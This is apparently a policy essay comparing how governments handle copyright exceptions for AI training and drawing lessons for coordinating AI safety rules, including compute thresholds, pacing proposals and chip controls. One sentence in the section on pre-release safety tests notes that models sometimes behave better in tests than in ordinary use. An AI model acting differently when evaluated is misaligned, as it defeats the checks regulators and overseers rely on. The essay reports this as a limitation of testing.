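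Since 2022, several governments have pointed to foreign law to justify broader copyright exceptions for AI training, but few have passed such exceptions. In a race to attract AI developers, governments would do both, and the exceptions would keep getting broader.

### The reasons governments gave

Japan's government presented its 2018 reform mainly as innovation policy. The Agency for Cultural Affairs said it would support new services based on AI, big data and connected devices. Foreign competition was part of the background. Before the 2009 reform, Japanese officials had worried that search engines serving Japan kept their servers abroad, partly because copying web pages was legally risky in Japan. Governments now have much the same fear about AI training. But the main aim in 2018 was to let companies in Japan build new services, and there is little sign that lawmakers expected foreign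 developers to move their training there.

Singapore had similar reasons. In the 2019 review that led to its Copyright Act, the government looked at other countries' exceptions and expected data analysis to create new businesses and reduce costs in many industries. Israel's Justice Ministry went a little further in 2022, writing that legal certainty would encourage innovation and make Israeli companies more competitive. But the ministry was interpreting an existing statute, so Israel did not change its law to compete.

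The UK government made the clearest official statement of this aim in June 2022. It listed the EU, Japan and Singapore as places with exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), said that these exceptions encourage AI developers to locate there, and argued that a broad exception would make Britain a more competitive location. In its December 2024 consultation, it warned that requiring a licence for all training would leave the UK less competitive than the EU and the United States. Both plans failed, though they meet the definition of jurisdictional competition.

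The reasons governments give for a policy are imperfect evidence of their motives. A minister who wants to help a domestic industry may find it easier to talk about foreign rivals, and one who wants to attract a particular company may prefer not to mention that company. The British documents are still good evidence because they named the rival countries and described how the law would attract investment.

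### The American argument about China

American companies mostly cite competition as a reason to keep the law permissive. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also asked the government to stop countries it considered less innovative from imposing their legal rules on American AI companies.

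President Trump made a similar argument on 23 July 2025, when he launched his administration's AI Action Plan. He said that nobody could run a successful AI programme if they had to pay for every article or book a model learned from, and that China was not paying. The plan itself contained no proposal on copyright. But two days earlier, the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that would let copyright owners sue companies for training on their works without consent.

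The administration has since tried to influence the courts rather than change the statute. In its March 2026 legislative recommendations, the White House said that training does not infringe copyright but recommended that Congress leave the question to judges. The Justice Department then made the competitiveness argument in its September 2026 statement in the OpenAI case. Congress has not changed the fair use section, so American policy still depends on the appeals courts.

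Chinese law does not state that developers may use whatever data they like, though OpenAI assumes this in its argument. China's rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to use data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property rights in training. The Copyright Law's list of permitted uses does not mention TDM.

Chinese courts have been more tolerant of training than these rules suggest. Two early cases concerned Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a website liable for generating pictures of him, but refused to order the removal of Ultraman images from the training data because the website had not trained the model. In the second case, users of a platform had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to fine-tune image models, which other people then used. The Hangzhou courts held the platform partly responsible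 for the infringing pictures, but reasoned that judges should be fairly tolerant of training and stricter about output. The courts did not decide in either case whether a company may train a large model on unlicensed works.

The Chinese government may settle the question itself. Wang Zhicheng, the head of the national copyright bureau, told a forum in Hong Kong in November 2026 that officials were studying rules on generative AI and copyright, according to 李 (2026), in *中宣部官員指香港是內地版權對接國際橋樑* ("Propaganda department official calls Hong Kong a bridge between mainland copyright and the world"). Wang added that the bureau would soon publish proposed changes to the regulations on collective management, under which societies license works for many owners. This could mean China is preparing for paid licences, though the two projects may be unrelated.

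The American argument is more persuasive as a claim about enforcement. If Chinese courts rarely punish unlicensed training, a strict statute does little to constrain Chinese developers. But its proponents often conflate having to pay for data with having no access to it. Anthropic continued to release leading models after its $1.5 billion settlement, though a duty to license every page on the open web would be much harder to bear.

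### Hong Kong's exception

Hong Kong's government consulted the public on copyright and AI in 2024 and received 62 written submissions. Copyright owners mostly opposed an exception, while most other respondents supported one. The government's *Enhancement of the Copyright Ordinance regarding Protection for Artificial Intelligence Technology Development* (2025), a paper for legislators, proposed to allow text and data mining (TDM) for both commercial and non-commercial purposes. It listed "boosting Hong Kong's competitiveness in the international I&T [innovation and technology] arena" among the expected benefits. It cited the EU, Japan and Singapore as precedents, and noted in a footnote that the UK was proposing an exception of the same scope.

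Hong Kong officials cited other countries' laws, and one country's unfinished plan, as reasons to change their own. But the exception they proposed was narrower than Japan's. Developers would have needed lawful access, could not have used infringing copies, and would have had to keep and disclose records of their sources. The Standard's *Copyright owners get to opt out amid AI law fears* reported that owners would also be able to opt out. The proposal would have been stricter than the law in Singapore, Hong Kong's most obvious rival, which has no opt-out or disclosure duty.

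The Hong Kong government promised a bill in the first half of 2025. None had appeared by the legislature's last regular meeting that year, according to *Text and Data Mining (TDM) Exception*, a University of Hong Kong guide for researchers. In February 2026 the legislator Nick Chan said the government was moving towards a code of conduct with an opt-out, as RTHK's *Lawmakers welcome HK$52m IP plan* (2026) reports. Chan still wanted to update the law so that Hong Kong could use data from across the border to become a centre for generative AI.

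According to Stephens (2026), in *AI Training and Copyright Licensing*, the government had concluded by September that there was no pressing need for legislation and that guidelines and voluntary licences would be enough. Stephens strongly favours copyright owners, but the lack of a bill and Chan's remarks are consistent with this account.

### Investment offers to Australia

Australia's government gave the firmest refusal. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, had raised the idea of a text and data mining exception, and technology companies were campaigning for one. On 26 October the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she promised creators certainty and said the government would consider a paid collective licence instead. The refusal also influenced the British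 debate. In March 2026 the House of Lords committee recommended that the UK rule out a commercial exception with an opt-out, which a summary on Mondaq described as "consistent with the Australian government's approach".

*Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic and other AI companies were offering Australia tens of billions in data centre investment in exchange for the right to train on Australian works. Stephens puts Anthropic's potential investment at $20 billion and describes a proposal for a $350 million industry fund to compensate copyright owners. *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted to be able to train legally in Australia before it listed on the stock exchange.

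In a speech that month, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese insisted that artists "must retain ownership and control of their work", according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*. But Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* notes that the government also wanted to attract investment and "unlock AI training in Australia". These aims conflict if developers will train in Australia only under a rule that lets them copy works without permission.

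A leak in September showed how the government might try to achieve both. The senator David Pocock tabled confidential consultation documents in parliament, which Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes. They contained two options:

- A developer that had made financial deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material that its owner had not digitally protected.
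- A developer would make deals with collecting societies and similar organisations, and those deals would also cover the works of people who were not members.

Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal spokesperson, called the proposal a TDM exception "with an opt-out bolted on". This fairly describes the first option, under which an illustrator with no deal would get nothing and would have to use technical protection to keep her drawings out of training. It fits the second option less well, because a collecting society could in principle pay non-members. But both options would reverse the default by letting developers use a work until its owner acted.

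OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, was visiting Australian officials the same week. She reportedly said the company was not ready to discuss training in Australia while the copyright barriers remained. Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, accused AI companies of using their size to pressure governments "one country at a time".

This is the best available evidence that developers try to trade investment for looser law, but it is weaker evidence that the investment depends on the law. In December 2025, weeks after Rowland's refusal, OpenAI agreed to become the first big customer of a new Australian data centre. In September 2026 Anthropic signed its first Australian deal, to lease part of a proposed $32 billion site in Queensland that still needed council approval. Information Age reports that Anthropic is expected to run its Claude models there but not train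 them unless the law changes. Australia may therefore get many of the buildings and jobs without an exception. Changing the law would add the training and any extra capacity that developers would build for it.

Australian politicians also heard opposite claims about whether licensing is feasible. *Technically impossible* (Neely, 2026) describes an October hearing at which Anthropic's envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, called it "technically impossible" to license every work needed to train a model in Australia. Trellis Data, an Australian start-up, said it already develops models profitably without weaker copyright. Neely points out that both could be right, because a specialised model needs far less text than a general-purpose chatbot.

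The government had not announced a decision by late October. In a letter published by the News Media Alliance (2026), copyright owners from several countries told Albanese that the leaked options were an exception "in all but name". On 22 October the Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026) still described an opt-out as under consideration. If parliament adopts one, Australia will have moved from an outright refusal to something like the EU's rule in under two years, and data centre investment will have been an openly discussed reason for the change.

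### Payment in India and Brazil

In a working paper of 8 December 2025, India's industry department recommended a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed if they paid royalties. The department rejected the commercial TDM exception that developers wanted, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. It also rejected the voluntary licensing that copyright owners wanted, so owners would be unable to refuse to license their works, according to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

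One central body would collect the royalties. They would depend on a developer's revenue and could cover past training, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*. With a revenue-based royalty, developers would not have to find every copyright owner before training starts, but the collecting body would have to decide how to divide the money between, for example, a novelist and a blogger.

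Under India's proposal, a developer would pay more than in Japan but could train on works whose owners had opted out in the EU. A wealthy company that mainly wants certainty might prefer this to the EU's rule. Stephens reports that the plan displeased almost everyone and has lost momentum, so existing Indian law still applies.

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would require commercial developers to disclose which protected works they used, pay for them, and leave out works whose owners refuse. Research organisations, libraries and museums would have an exception for non-commercial work. The Chamber of Deputies was still debating the bill at the end of 2025. It is the clearest example of a legislature moving towards stricter rules while other governments worried about losing investment.

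### A race to the middle?

Sag and Yu accept that countries compete but think the competition leads somewhere other than the bottom. They surveyed the United States, Israel, Japan, the UK, the EU, Singapore, China and the United Arab Emirates, and found an emerging agreement that developers may train without permission in some circumstances. They give three causes:

- Copyright everywhere protects expression and leaves ideas and facts free, which makes it easier to accept copying that only extracts information.
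- Governments fear falling behind in AI.
- Lawmakers prefer a compromise to either extreme, which Sag and Yu call a "race to the middle".

They also name developments that could disrupt the agreement, including American lawsuits, licensing deals and the EU's AI Act. In their view, governments that have not yet reformed their laws have several models to choose from and "little reason for hesitation".

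Few scholars have replied to Sag and Yu directly, but other surveys differ in emphasis. A year before them, Rättzén found "considerable divergence" between national laws. *Control and Compensation*, which compares eight jurisdictions, describes some lawmakers shifting the balance towards AI companies and others towards copyright owners. Stephens argues that support for TDM exceptions is now declining, citing mainly Australia and Hong Kong.

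These accounts are compatible, because countries can agree that some unlicensed training should be lawful and still disagree about whether a company may train a commercial chatbot. The British exception for non-commercial research is part of the convergence Sag and Yu describe, but OpenAI could not rely on it to train a commercial model. The remaining differences between countries are what matter to a developer choosing where to train.

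Governments' decisions on commercial training show a change over time:

| Year | Government | Decision | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Japan | Passed a broad exception | In force since 2019 |
| 2019 | EU | Passed an exception with an opt-out | In force, under review |
| 2021 | Singapore | Passed a broad exception | In force |
| 2022 | UK | Planned a broad exception | Dropped in 2023 |
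| 2022 | Israel | Published an opinion that fair use usually covers training | Untested in court |
| 2024 | Brazil | Senate voted for disclosure and payment | Sent to the Chamber of Deputies |
| 2024 | UK | Proposed an exception with an opt-out | No longer preferred in 2026 |
| 2025 | Hong Kong | Planned an exception | Reportedly dropped in 2026 |
| 2025 | Australia | Ruled out an exception | Considering an opt-out scheme |
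| 2025 | India | Proposed a compulsory licence | Not enacted |

Japan, the EU and Singapore passed their exceptions before ChatGPT came out, and Israel published its opinion just afterwards. None of the later plans for a broader exception has become law, even though competition between countries had become a more popular argument for one. The most likely explanation is that creators had little reason to fight an obscure rule about data analysis in 2018, but by 2024 they knew that a chatbot might compete with them.

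Ten decisions are too few to prove a trend, and the Australian government could still reverse its decision. So far, the decisions don't fit a race to the bottom well. They fit Sag and Yu's race to the middle somewhat better, provided that the middle includes payment schemes like India's. "Convergence" would then cover rules as different as Japan's exception, which requires no payment, and a royalty on revenue.

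### How far the three-step test limits competition

The three-step test should in theory limit how far countries can loosen copyright to attract AI developers, because a country that allowed all copying for AI would break its treaty obligations. The Copyright Alliance's *Five Problems with Foreign Government AI Copyright Proposals* argues that broad AI exceptions already fail the test, because a rule that permits every kind of mining for AI development is a general permission for mass copying and so cannot be a "special case". Szpunar reached the opposite conclusion about the EU's exception, which is narrower because owners can opt out.

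The World Trade Organization (WTO) has applied the test to a copyright exception only once. An American law of 1998 let many restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. The EU complained, and in 2000 a WTO panel found that the exemption covered about 70% of restaurants and bars and 45% of shops. The panel interpreted the three steps as follows:

1. A special case must be clearly defined and narrow in its reach.
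2. An exception conflicts with normal exploitation if the free uses compete with the ways owners normally earn money from that right, including ways likely to become important.
3. Prejudice to owners is unreasonable if the exception causes, or could cause, an unreasonable loss of income.

The exemption failed all three steps. By the same reasoning, an exception that covers most text on the open web could fail the first step. A government could answer that the exception permits only computational analysis and that readers still have to pay for the works.

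The second step could become harder to satisfy over time. Almost nobody sold training licences when Japan passed its exception in 2018, so developers who copied for free weren't depriving rights holders of a normal source of income. Publishers and record companies now sell such licences regularly. An exception that was compatible with the treaties when parliament passed it might later conflict with them, even if its wording hasn't changed.

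Japan's proviso about harm to copyright owners gives its courts a way to avoid that conflict. Hong Kong's officials openly based the conditions of their planned exception on the test, so the test has influenced how governments draft exceptions even where nobody has enforced it.

Enforcement is weak. A novelist cannot sue Japan at the WTO because only member governments can bring a case. The novelist's government would first have to hold consultations with Japan, then ask for a panel. If it won and Japan did not comply, it could eventually impose trade sanctions. Berne Convention disputes can also go to the International Court of Justice, but no country has used that procedure.

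The American music case shows why a government might not bother to complain about another country's copyright exception. Arbitrators valued the EU's loss at about €1.2 million a year, and the United States paid $3.3 million to cover three years but has never repealed the exemption. A broad AI exception could cause much larger losses, but a complaining government would have to estimate how much its copyright owners would have earned from licences that mostly do not exist yet.

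Appeals are another obstacle. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since it lost its quorum in December 2019, so a country that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing. The EU, the UK, Japan and Singapore have agreed to use arbitration instead in disputes with each other. The United States has not joined them, so it could block a ruling against fair use.

The governments best able to bring a case also have reasons not to. The EU has its own commercial exception, Article 4, and a strict ruling against Japan could be used against it. The United States has traditionally pressed other countries to strengthen copyright, but its Justice Department now argues that training is fair use. Britain has a strict law and large creative industries, but it has twice considered loosening that law and might want to do so again.

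The test has more force in the EU, where it is part of the copyright directives and judges can use it to interpret an exception narrowly. No government had to help Like Company bring the test before Szpunar.

A simpler treaty rule, national treatment, may limit some of the newer payment schemes. It generally requires a country to give foreign copyright owners the same protection as its own. According to Stephens, Anthropic proposed a compulsory licence for Australia that would pay only Australian owners, which he thinks would break this rule. Brazil's bill raises a similar problem because it would pay owners living abroad only if their country gave Brazilians equivalent rights. A scheme that also had to pay foreign owners would send much of the money abroad, since most of the text and music in a training dataset comes from other countries. That makes a royalty less attractive to a finance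 minister and a free exception somewhat more attractive.

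## What this implies for coordinating other AI rules

A country that requires safety tests or protects personal data has the same problem as one that lets copyright owners opt out: a developer may be able to do the regulated work somewhere else. Some rules are much easier to escape this way than others. The copyright disputes suggest four tests for predicting which:

1. The act: does the rule apply to training a model, possessing it, selling it or what it outputs?
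2. The cost of moving: how expensive is it to do that act in another country?
3. Detection: can anyone find a breach by examining the finished model?
4. The market: how much business would the company lose by breaking the rule or leaving?

The EU's opt-out does badly on these tests because it restricts copying, which developers can easily move abroad, and because people can rarely tell from a finished model whether its developer left out a particular page. Before the AI Act, a developer that trained abroad could also ignore opt-outs without risking its European sales. GEMA's claim over song lyrics is much harder to escape, because it concerns servers and users in Germany and GEMA could prove it with simple prompts.

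Whether it is cheaper for a company to obey a rule or break it depends on both the chance of getting caught and the size of the market it would lose. Suppose a safety rule costs a company $200 million to obey, and a company caught breaking it loses a market worth $5 billion in profit. If the chance of getting caught is 2%, the expected loss is $100 million, so breaking the rule is cheaper. At 10%, the expected loss is $500 million, so obeying is cheaper. A small country has less business to withhold, so it depends more on detection.

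### Five kinds of rule

| Rule | Act | Cost of moving | Can the finished model show a breach? | Market at stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU notification above a computing threshold | Sale, judged by how much computing the training used | High, because customers stay put | Barely | The EU |
| Safety tests before release | Release or sale | High, except for open weights | Often | The country that requires the tests |
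| EU data protection | Use of personal data | Low for training, high for serving users | Sometimes | The EU, if the company has customers there |
| Liability for harm | Causing damage | High | The damage is visible, but its cause may not be | Wherever courts can reach the company's assets |
| Rules for models used only inside a company | Training and internal use | Fairly low | No, because outsiders do not have the model | None, unless the rule also affects other sales |

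Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. Engineers estimate the number of operations by multiplying the model's parameters (its weights) by the number of training tokens, then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations on 15 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ on 20 trillion, which is above it. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters but not the tokens, so a regulator would need the developer's records or its cloud provider's bills.

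Companies can also escape a rule without going abroad. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose "avoision". When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, for example, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make similar crops that the rules did not cover. An AI developer could likewise stop training just below the threshold at which a rule applies. Yew and colleagues had little evidence that companies were doing this in response to the AI Act, which was still new. They cite estimates that complying could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems, which is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run.

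Safety tests before release are harder to escape than copyright rules on training. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and wanted the release of unsafe ones "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's accompanying proposal tied fines to worldwide revenue and increased them for repeated violations, so a company could not shrink its fine by moving its sales abroad. A regulator can check a finished model by giving it the tasks the developer should have tested, such as planning a cyberattack. This check is imperfect, because models sometimes behave better in tests than in ordinary use, but regulators have no comparable way to check whether a developer respected copyright opt-outs. Open weights are the main gap, because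 a developer can publish them in a country that requires no tests, and no government can then reverse the release.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Training abroad therefore doesn't exempt a company that wants European users, as most chatbot providers do. The GDPR is harder to enforce against a company that doesn't want European users. Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of photographs from the internet for a facial recognition service. When the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview replied that it had no customers or offices in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

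Moving training abroad gives a developer little protection from liability, because liability depends on where people suffer harm. Under the Rome II Regulation, an EU court generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurred. The victim still has to show what caused the damage, and the evidence may be on foreign servers. A court also cannot make a company pay more than it owns, so liability is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. Amodei wants to keep ordinary liability and add regulation, because he thinks neither is enough alone. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

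Models that a company never sells are the hardest case. A developer could use its best model to write code or design the next model without releasing it to customers. Under a recital in the AI Act, the rules for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. California, by contrast, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But nobody outside the company can test such a model without the company's cooperation, and a government ban would not cost the company any sales of that model.

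### The Brussels effect

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules that companies follow elsewhere. Bradford gives five conditions for it:

- The EU market is large.
- Regulators have the expertise and power to enforce the rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The people or products they protect cannot easily move out of reach.
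- Making separate versions for different markets is impractical or too expensive.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to the Commission's proposed AI Act. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies sell EU-compliant products in other countries, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. For the de facto effect, they start with a company that has already decided to stay in the EU. Leaving aside the cost of meeting other countries' rules, their condition for selling the same product everywhere is:

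**Lost revenue + extra running costs < cost of keeping two versions**

The left side counts only what the company loses outside the EU by selling the compliant version there.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year outside the EU, and training a second model would cost $500 million. If leaving out pages with European opt-outs made the model slightly worse and cut that revenue by 3%, the developer would lose $300 million and do better with one model. If revenue fell by 8%, it would lose $800 million and do better with two.

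If a developer has to remove data before training and wants versions with and without that data, it has to train two models. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking" because the change comes at the start of development. Blocking certain answers for German users doesn't require early forking, because the developer can add a filter to the same model. Rules on training are therefore more likely than rules on output to spread through the Brussels effect, even though regulators find training rules harder to check. OpenAI's and Google's crawler settings fit this prediction, since they have no separate option for European websites.

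Data protection provides some evidence that companies extend EU rules to users elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a student thesis from 2019, the year after the GDPR took effect, which found that 58% of popular websites gave Americans the EU rights to erase their data and to transfer it to another service. Some of those websites may have been preparing for California's privacy law, which took effect in 2020. The number of countries that copy a law can be a poor measure of its effect. More than a dozen countries adopted versions of the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, but the directive had led to few significant lawsuits in the EU itself.

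The theory also assumes that companies stay in the EU market. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU had at least 15% of the world AI market, which is a good reason to stay if compliance is cheap. But a developer that had to license every page it trained on might prefer to leave.

### Arbitrage and fragmentation

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold are more doubtful about the Brussels effect. They describe regulation as a game in which a government makes a rule, companies comply, evade the rule or leave the market, and the government decides whether to tolerate evasion or enforce more aggressively. Companies play this game in several countries at once and can use a lenient government's offer to pressure a strict one, much as AI companies have done in Australia.

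They see four possible global outcomes. Countries might keep different rules and accept some evasion, agree on common rules, follow the strictest large market, or split into separate markets that each need their own products. They expect a mixture, with countries acting separately on areas such as computing and training data and cooperating where the benefits are clear. They think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, and point out that Meta and Apple delayed products in Europe or kept them out.

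Those delays are reasonable evidence that companies will sometimes withhold a product instead of adapting it worldwide. But a delay may end in compliance, and most large Western developers have since signed the EU's Code of Practice. The prediction also relied on the Trump administration's deregulation in early 2025, but by late 2026 several American developers were asking for stricter rules.

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If countries tolerate different rules, companies can move to the lenient countries. If each country applies its own rules to every model sold there, this prevents some arbitrage, but companies may have to build separate models or leave the market. Lancieri expects this trade-off to push countries with similar interests to form clubs. Copyright offers only weak evidence that companies move to lenient countries,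 since no developer is known to have moved its training mainly for copyright reasons.

### Why pacing depends on location

The newest proposals concern how fast developers may improve their models. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

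Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the problem in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, two rivals would both be better off if both held back, but each gains by going ahead, whatever the other does. A national law can solve this for companies in one country, but the same dilemma remains between countries.

Four months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for the US. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators who work inside each company, and it would limit how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the two provisions that depend most on location:

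- The government could block training or internal use of a model, as well as its release, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

Amodei's June proposal applied to the release of models, so the government could have enforced it against any developer that wanted American customers, wherever it trained its model. The November plan also covers work done before a model is sold and work on models that are never sold. A government can stop that work only if it has authority over the company, its staff or its computers.

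Congress could close part of this gap by regulating American companies wherever they operate. American law already forbids them to bribe foreign officials, even abroad. A pacing law written this way would stop Anthropic from moving a prohibited training run to Malaysia. It would not bind a Chinese developer with no business in the US, or a new company that former Anthropic staff founded in another country.

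The waiting period would be particularly easy to evade without inspectors. A developer can quickly copy weights to a foreign server, and nobody can tell from the next model's weights which older model helped design it. Evaluators inside the company could see the code, the computing records and the staff's instructions, none of which a buyer of the finished model can see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the November plan, Amodei (2026) calls these evaluators the key step for verifying promises about pacing and compares them with the supervisors who work inside some banks.

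So far, the slowdowns are voluntary. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and will try a 14-day waiting period. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes as voluntary.

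Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. In the same model, a 14-day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress. A 60–90 day waiting period would postpone it by about two months. These are medians from a very uncertain model, but the reasoning is sound. A pause in one activity achieves little if the company can spend the time on another. Amodei could still be right that the six-week delay was commercially expensive.

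Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how long a slowdown needs to be. In the September essay, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that the US could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. The US could do much of this alone if a short delay is enough, but if a decade is needed, an American law would mostly change which country builds the dangerous models first.

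### Where copyright is a poor guide

Most copyright disputes are between private parties over money. If a developer avoids a licence by training in Japan, a Hungarian publisher loses income, and a court or a levy could compensate it later. But an unsafe model could help someone attack a hospital in a country that had no part in building the model, and no payment would undo the deaths. Copyright is therefore a better guide to how companies evade rules than to how much governments should spend on preventing evasion.

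Lenient countries also face different incentives on safety than on copyright. A country that allows unlicensed training gets the investment while many of the losses fall on foreign authors, whereas allowing reckless training puts its own citizens at risk along with everyone else. Governments therefore have a stronger reason to cooperate on safety rules, but they may still not do so. Greenhouse gases also harm the countries that emit them, yet governments have spent decades arguing over who should cut emissions.

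Large training runs are also easier to find than copied web pages, because they need so many chips and so much power. An Nvidia H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can sustain about 400 trillion operations a second in training. A run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy roughly 10,000 of them for a month and use about 14 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres could supply. A run a hundred times larger would need about a million chips to finish in the same time and would use about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips would reduce these figures, but a government would still have trouble hiding a site of that size from satellites.

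Visibility therefore helps regulators with the very largest runs and much less with models just above the EU's threshold. An inspector who finds a data centre still has to learn whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, since the same machines can do either. The concentration of computing helps regulators more. The United States and China have about 90% of the performance of the large AI clusters that Epoch AI tracks, so an agreement between their governments could cover most frontier training, whereas no two countries could settle where developers may copy web pages.

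### Ways to coordinate

| Method | Who has to agree | Does it reach models that companies never sell? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market-access conditions | One large market | Only if the conditions cover the whole company |
| Mutual recognition | The regulators involved | Only if the home regulator covers them |
| Shared technical standards | Standards bodies and developers | Only if a law or the developer applies them internally |
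| Common minimum | Most countries with leading developers | Yes, if it covers training and internal use |
| Control of chips | The few countries that make them or their equipment | Yes, if the developer needs those chips |

Market-access conditions are the easiest method to start with, because a single large market can impose them without waiting for anyone else. They suit safety tests, where the regulator can examine the product, better than rules on training, as the dispute over Recital 106 shows. A government could extend them by making sales depend on how the whole company behaves. In banking, for example, after BCCI collapsed in a fraud scandal in 1991, the United States generally required foreign banks to be comprehensively supervised at home before they could open US branches. A similar AI rule would let a company sell a chatbot only if an independent body also supervised the company's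 unreleased models, though a developer with no interest in foreign customers could ignore the rule.

Under mutual recognition, a country accepts another's tests or rules as good enough, so a developer need not repeat the same evaluation in every market. Developers may then choose the most lenient tester in the group. Recognition can also fail in court. The EU twice accepted an American scheme for protecting Europeans' data, but the Court of Justice struck down both decisions, in 2015 and 2020, because the protection was inadequate. For AI, recognition would work best among countries that already run similar tests and can inspect each other's testers.

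Shared technical standards make rules easier to follow. A common opt-out signal would save developers from interpreting thousands of terms of use, and a common method of counting training operations would prevent arguments over who has crossed a threshold. But standards don't give developers a reason to comply. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, for example. Standards are most useful as part of the other methods, particularly mutual recognition, because regulators cannot compare tests that measure different things.

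The global minimum tax is the most ambitious model. More than 130 countries backed it in 2021. It sets a minimum rate of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%, the parent company's country can collect the $100 million difference. If it does not, other countries where the group operates may collect it. The low-tax country then gains little from its low rate and has reason to collect the money itself.

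Countries could agree on a minimum set of safety measures that works like the global minimum tax. If the country where a developer trains its models did not require outside evaluation, the developer's home country would. If the home country also refused, the countries where the developer sells could require it. This would remove most of the advantage of moving to a lenient country. But a government can collect missing tax years later, while a skipped safety measure may be useless once the model has been stolen or has caused harm. In January 2026, the countries participating in the minimum tax also agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the rules that let other countries collect the difference. A similar exemption for AI would leave out most of the leading developers. The Berne Convention already sets a common minimum for copyright, and its weak enforcement suggests that a minimum for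 AI might be poorly enforced too.

Controlling chips avoids some of these problems because a developer needs chips wherever it trains. Anthropic calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI and notes that American companies develop the best ones. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei backs three bills on chips, including the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to verify the location of advanced chips. That would make it harder to smuggle chips or move them secretly to a lenient country. It would not reveal what a chip's user was training, and engineers could still travel to use chips rented in another country, as Chinese engineers did in Malaysia. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing, governments will also have to control more chips or accept more exceptions.

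Chip controls could help or hinder an agreement with China. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls", but Chinese officials may reasonably ask what they would gain from slowing down if the controls stayed in place. Some Chinese observers are also suspicious of the companies' motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before it called for a slowdown in June. Inspectors trusted by both governments could ease some of that suspicion, but each government would have to let them into data centres it considers important to its security.
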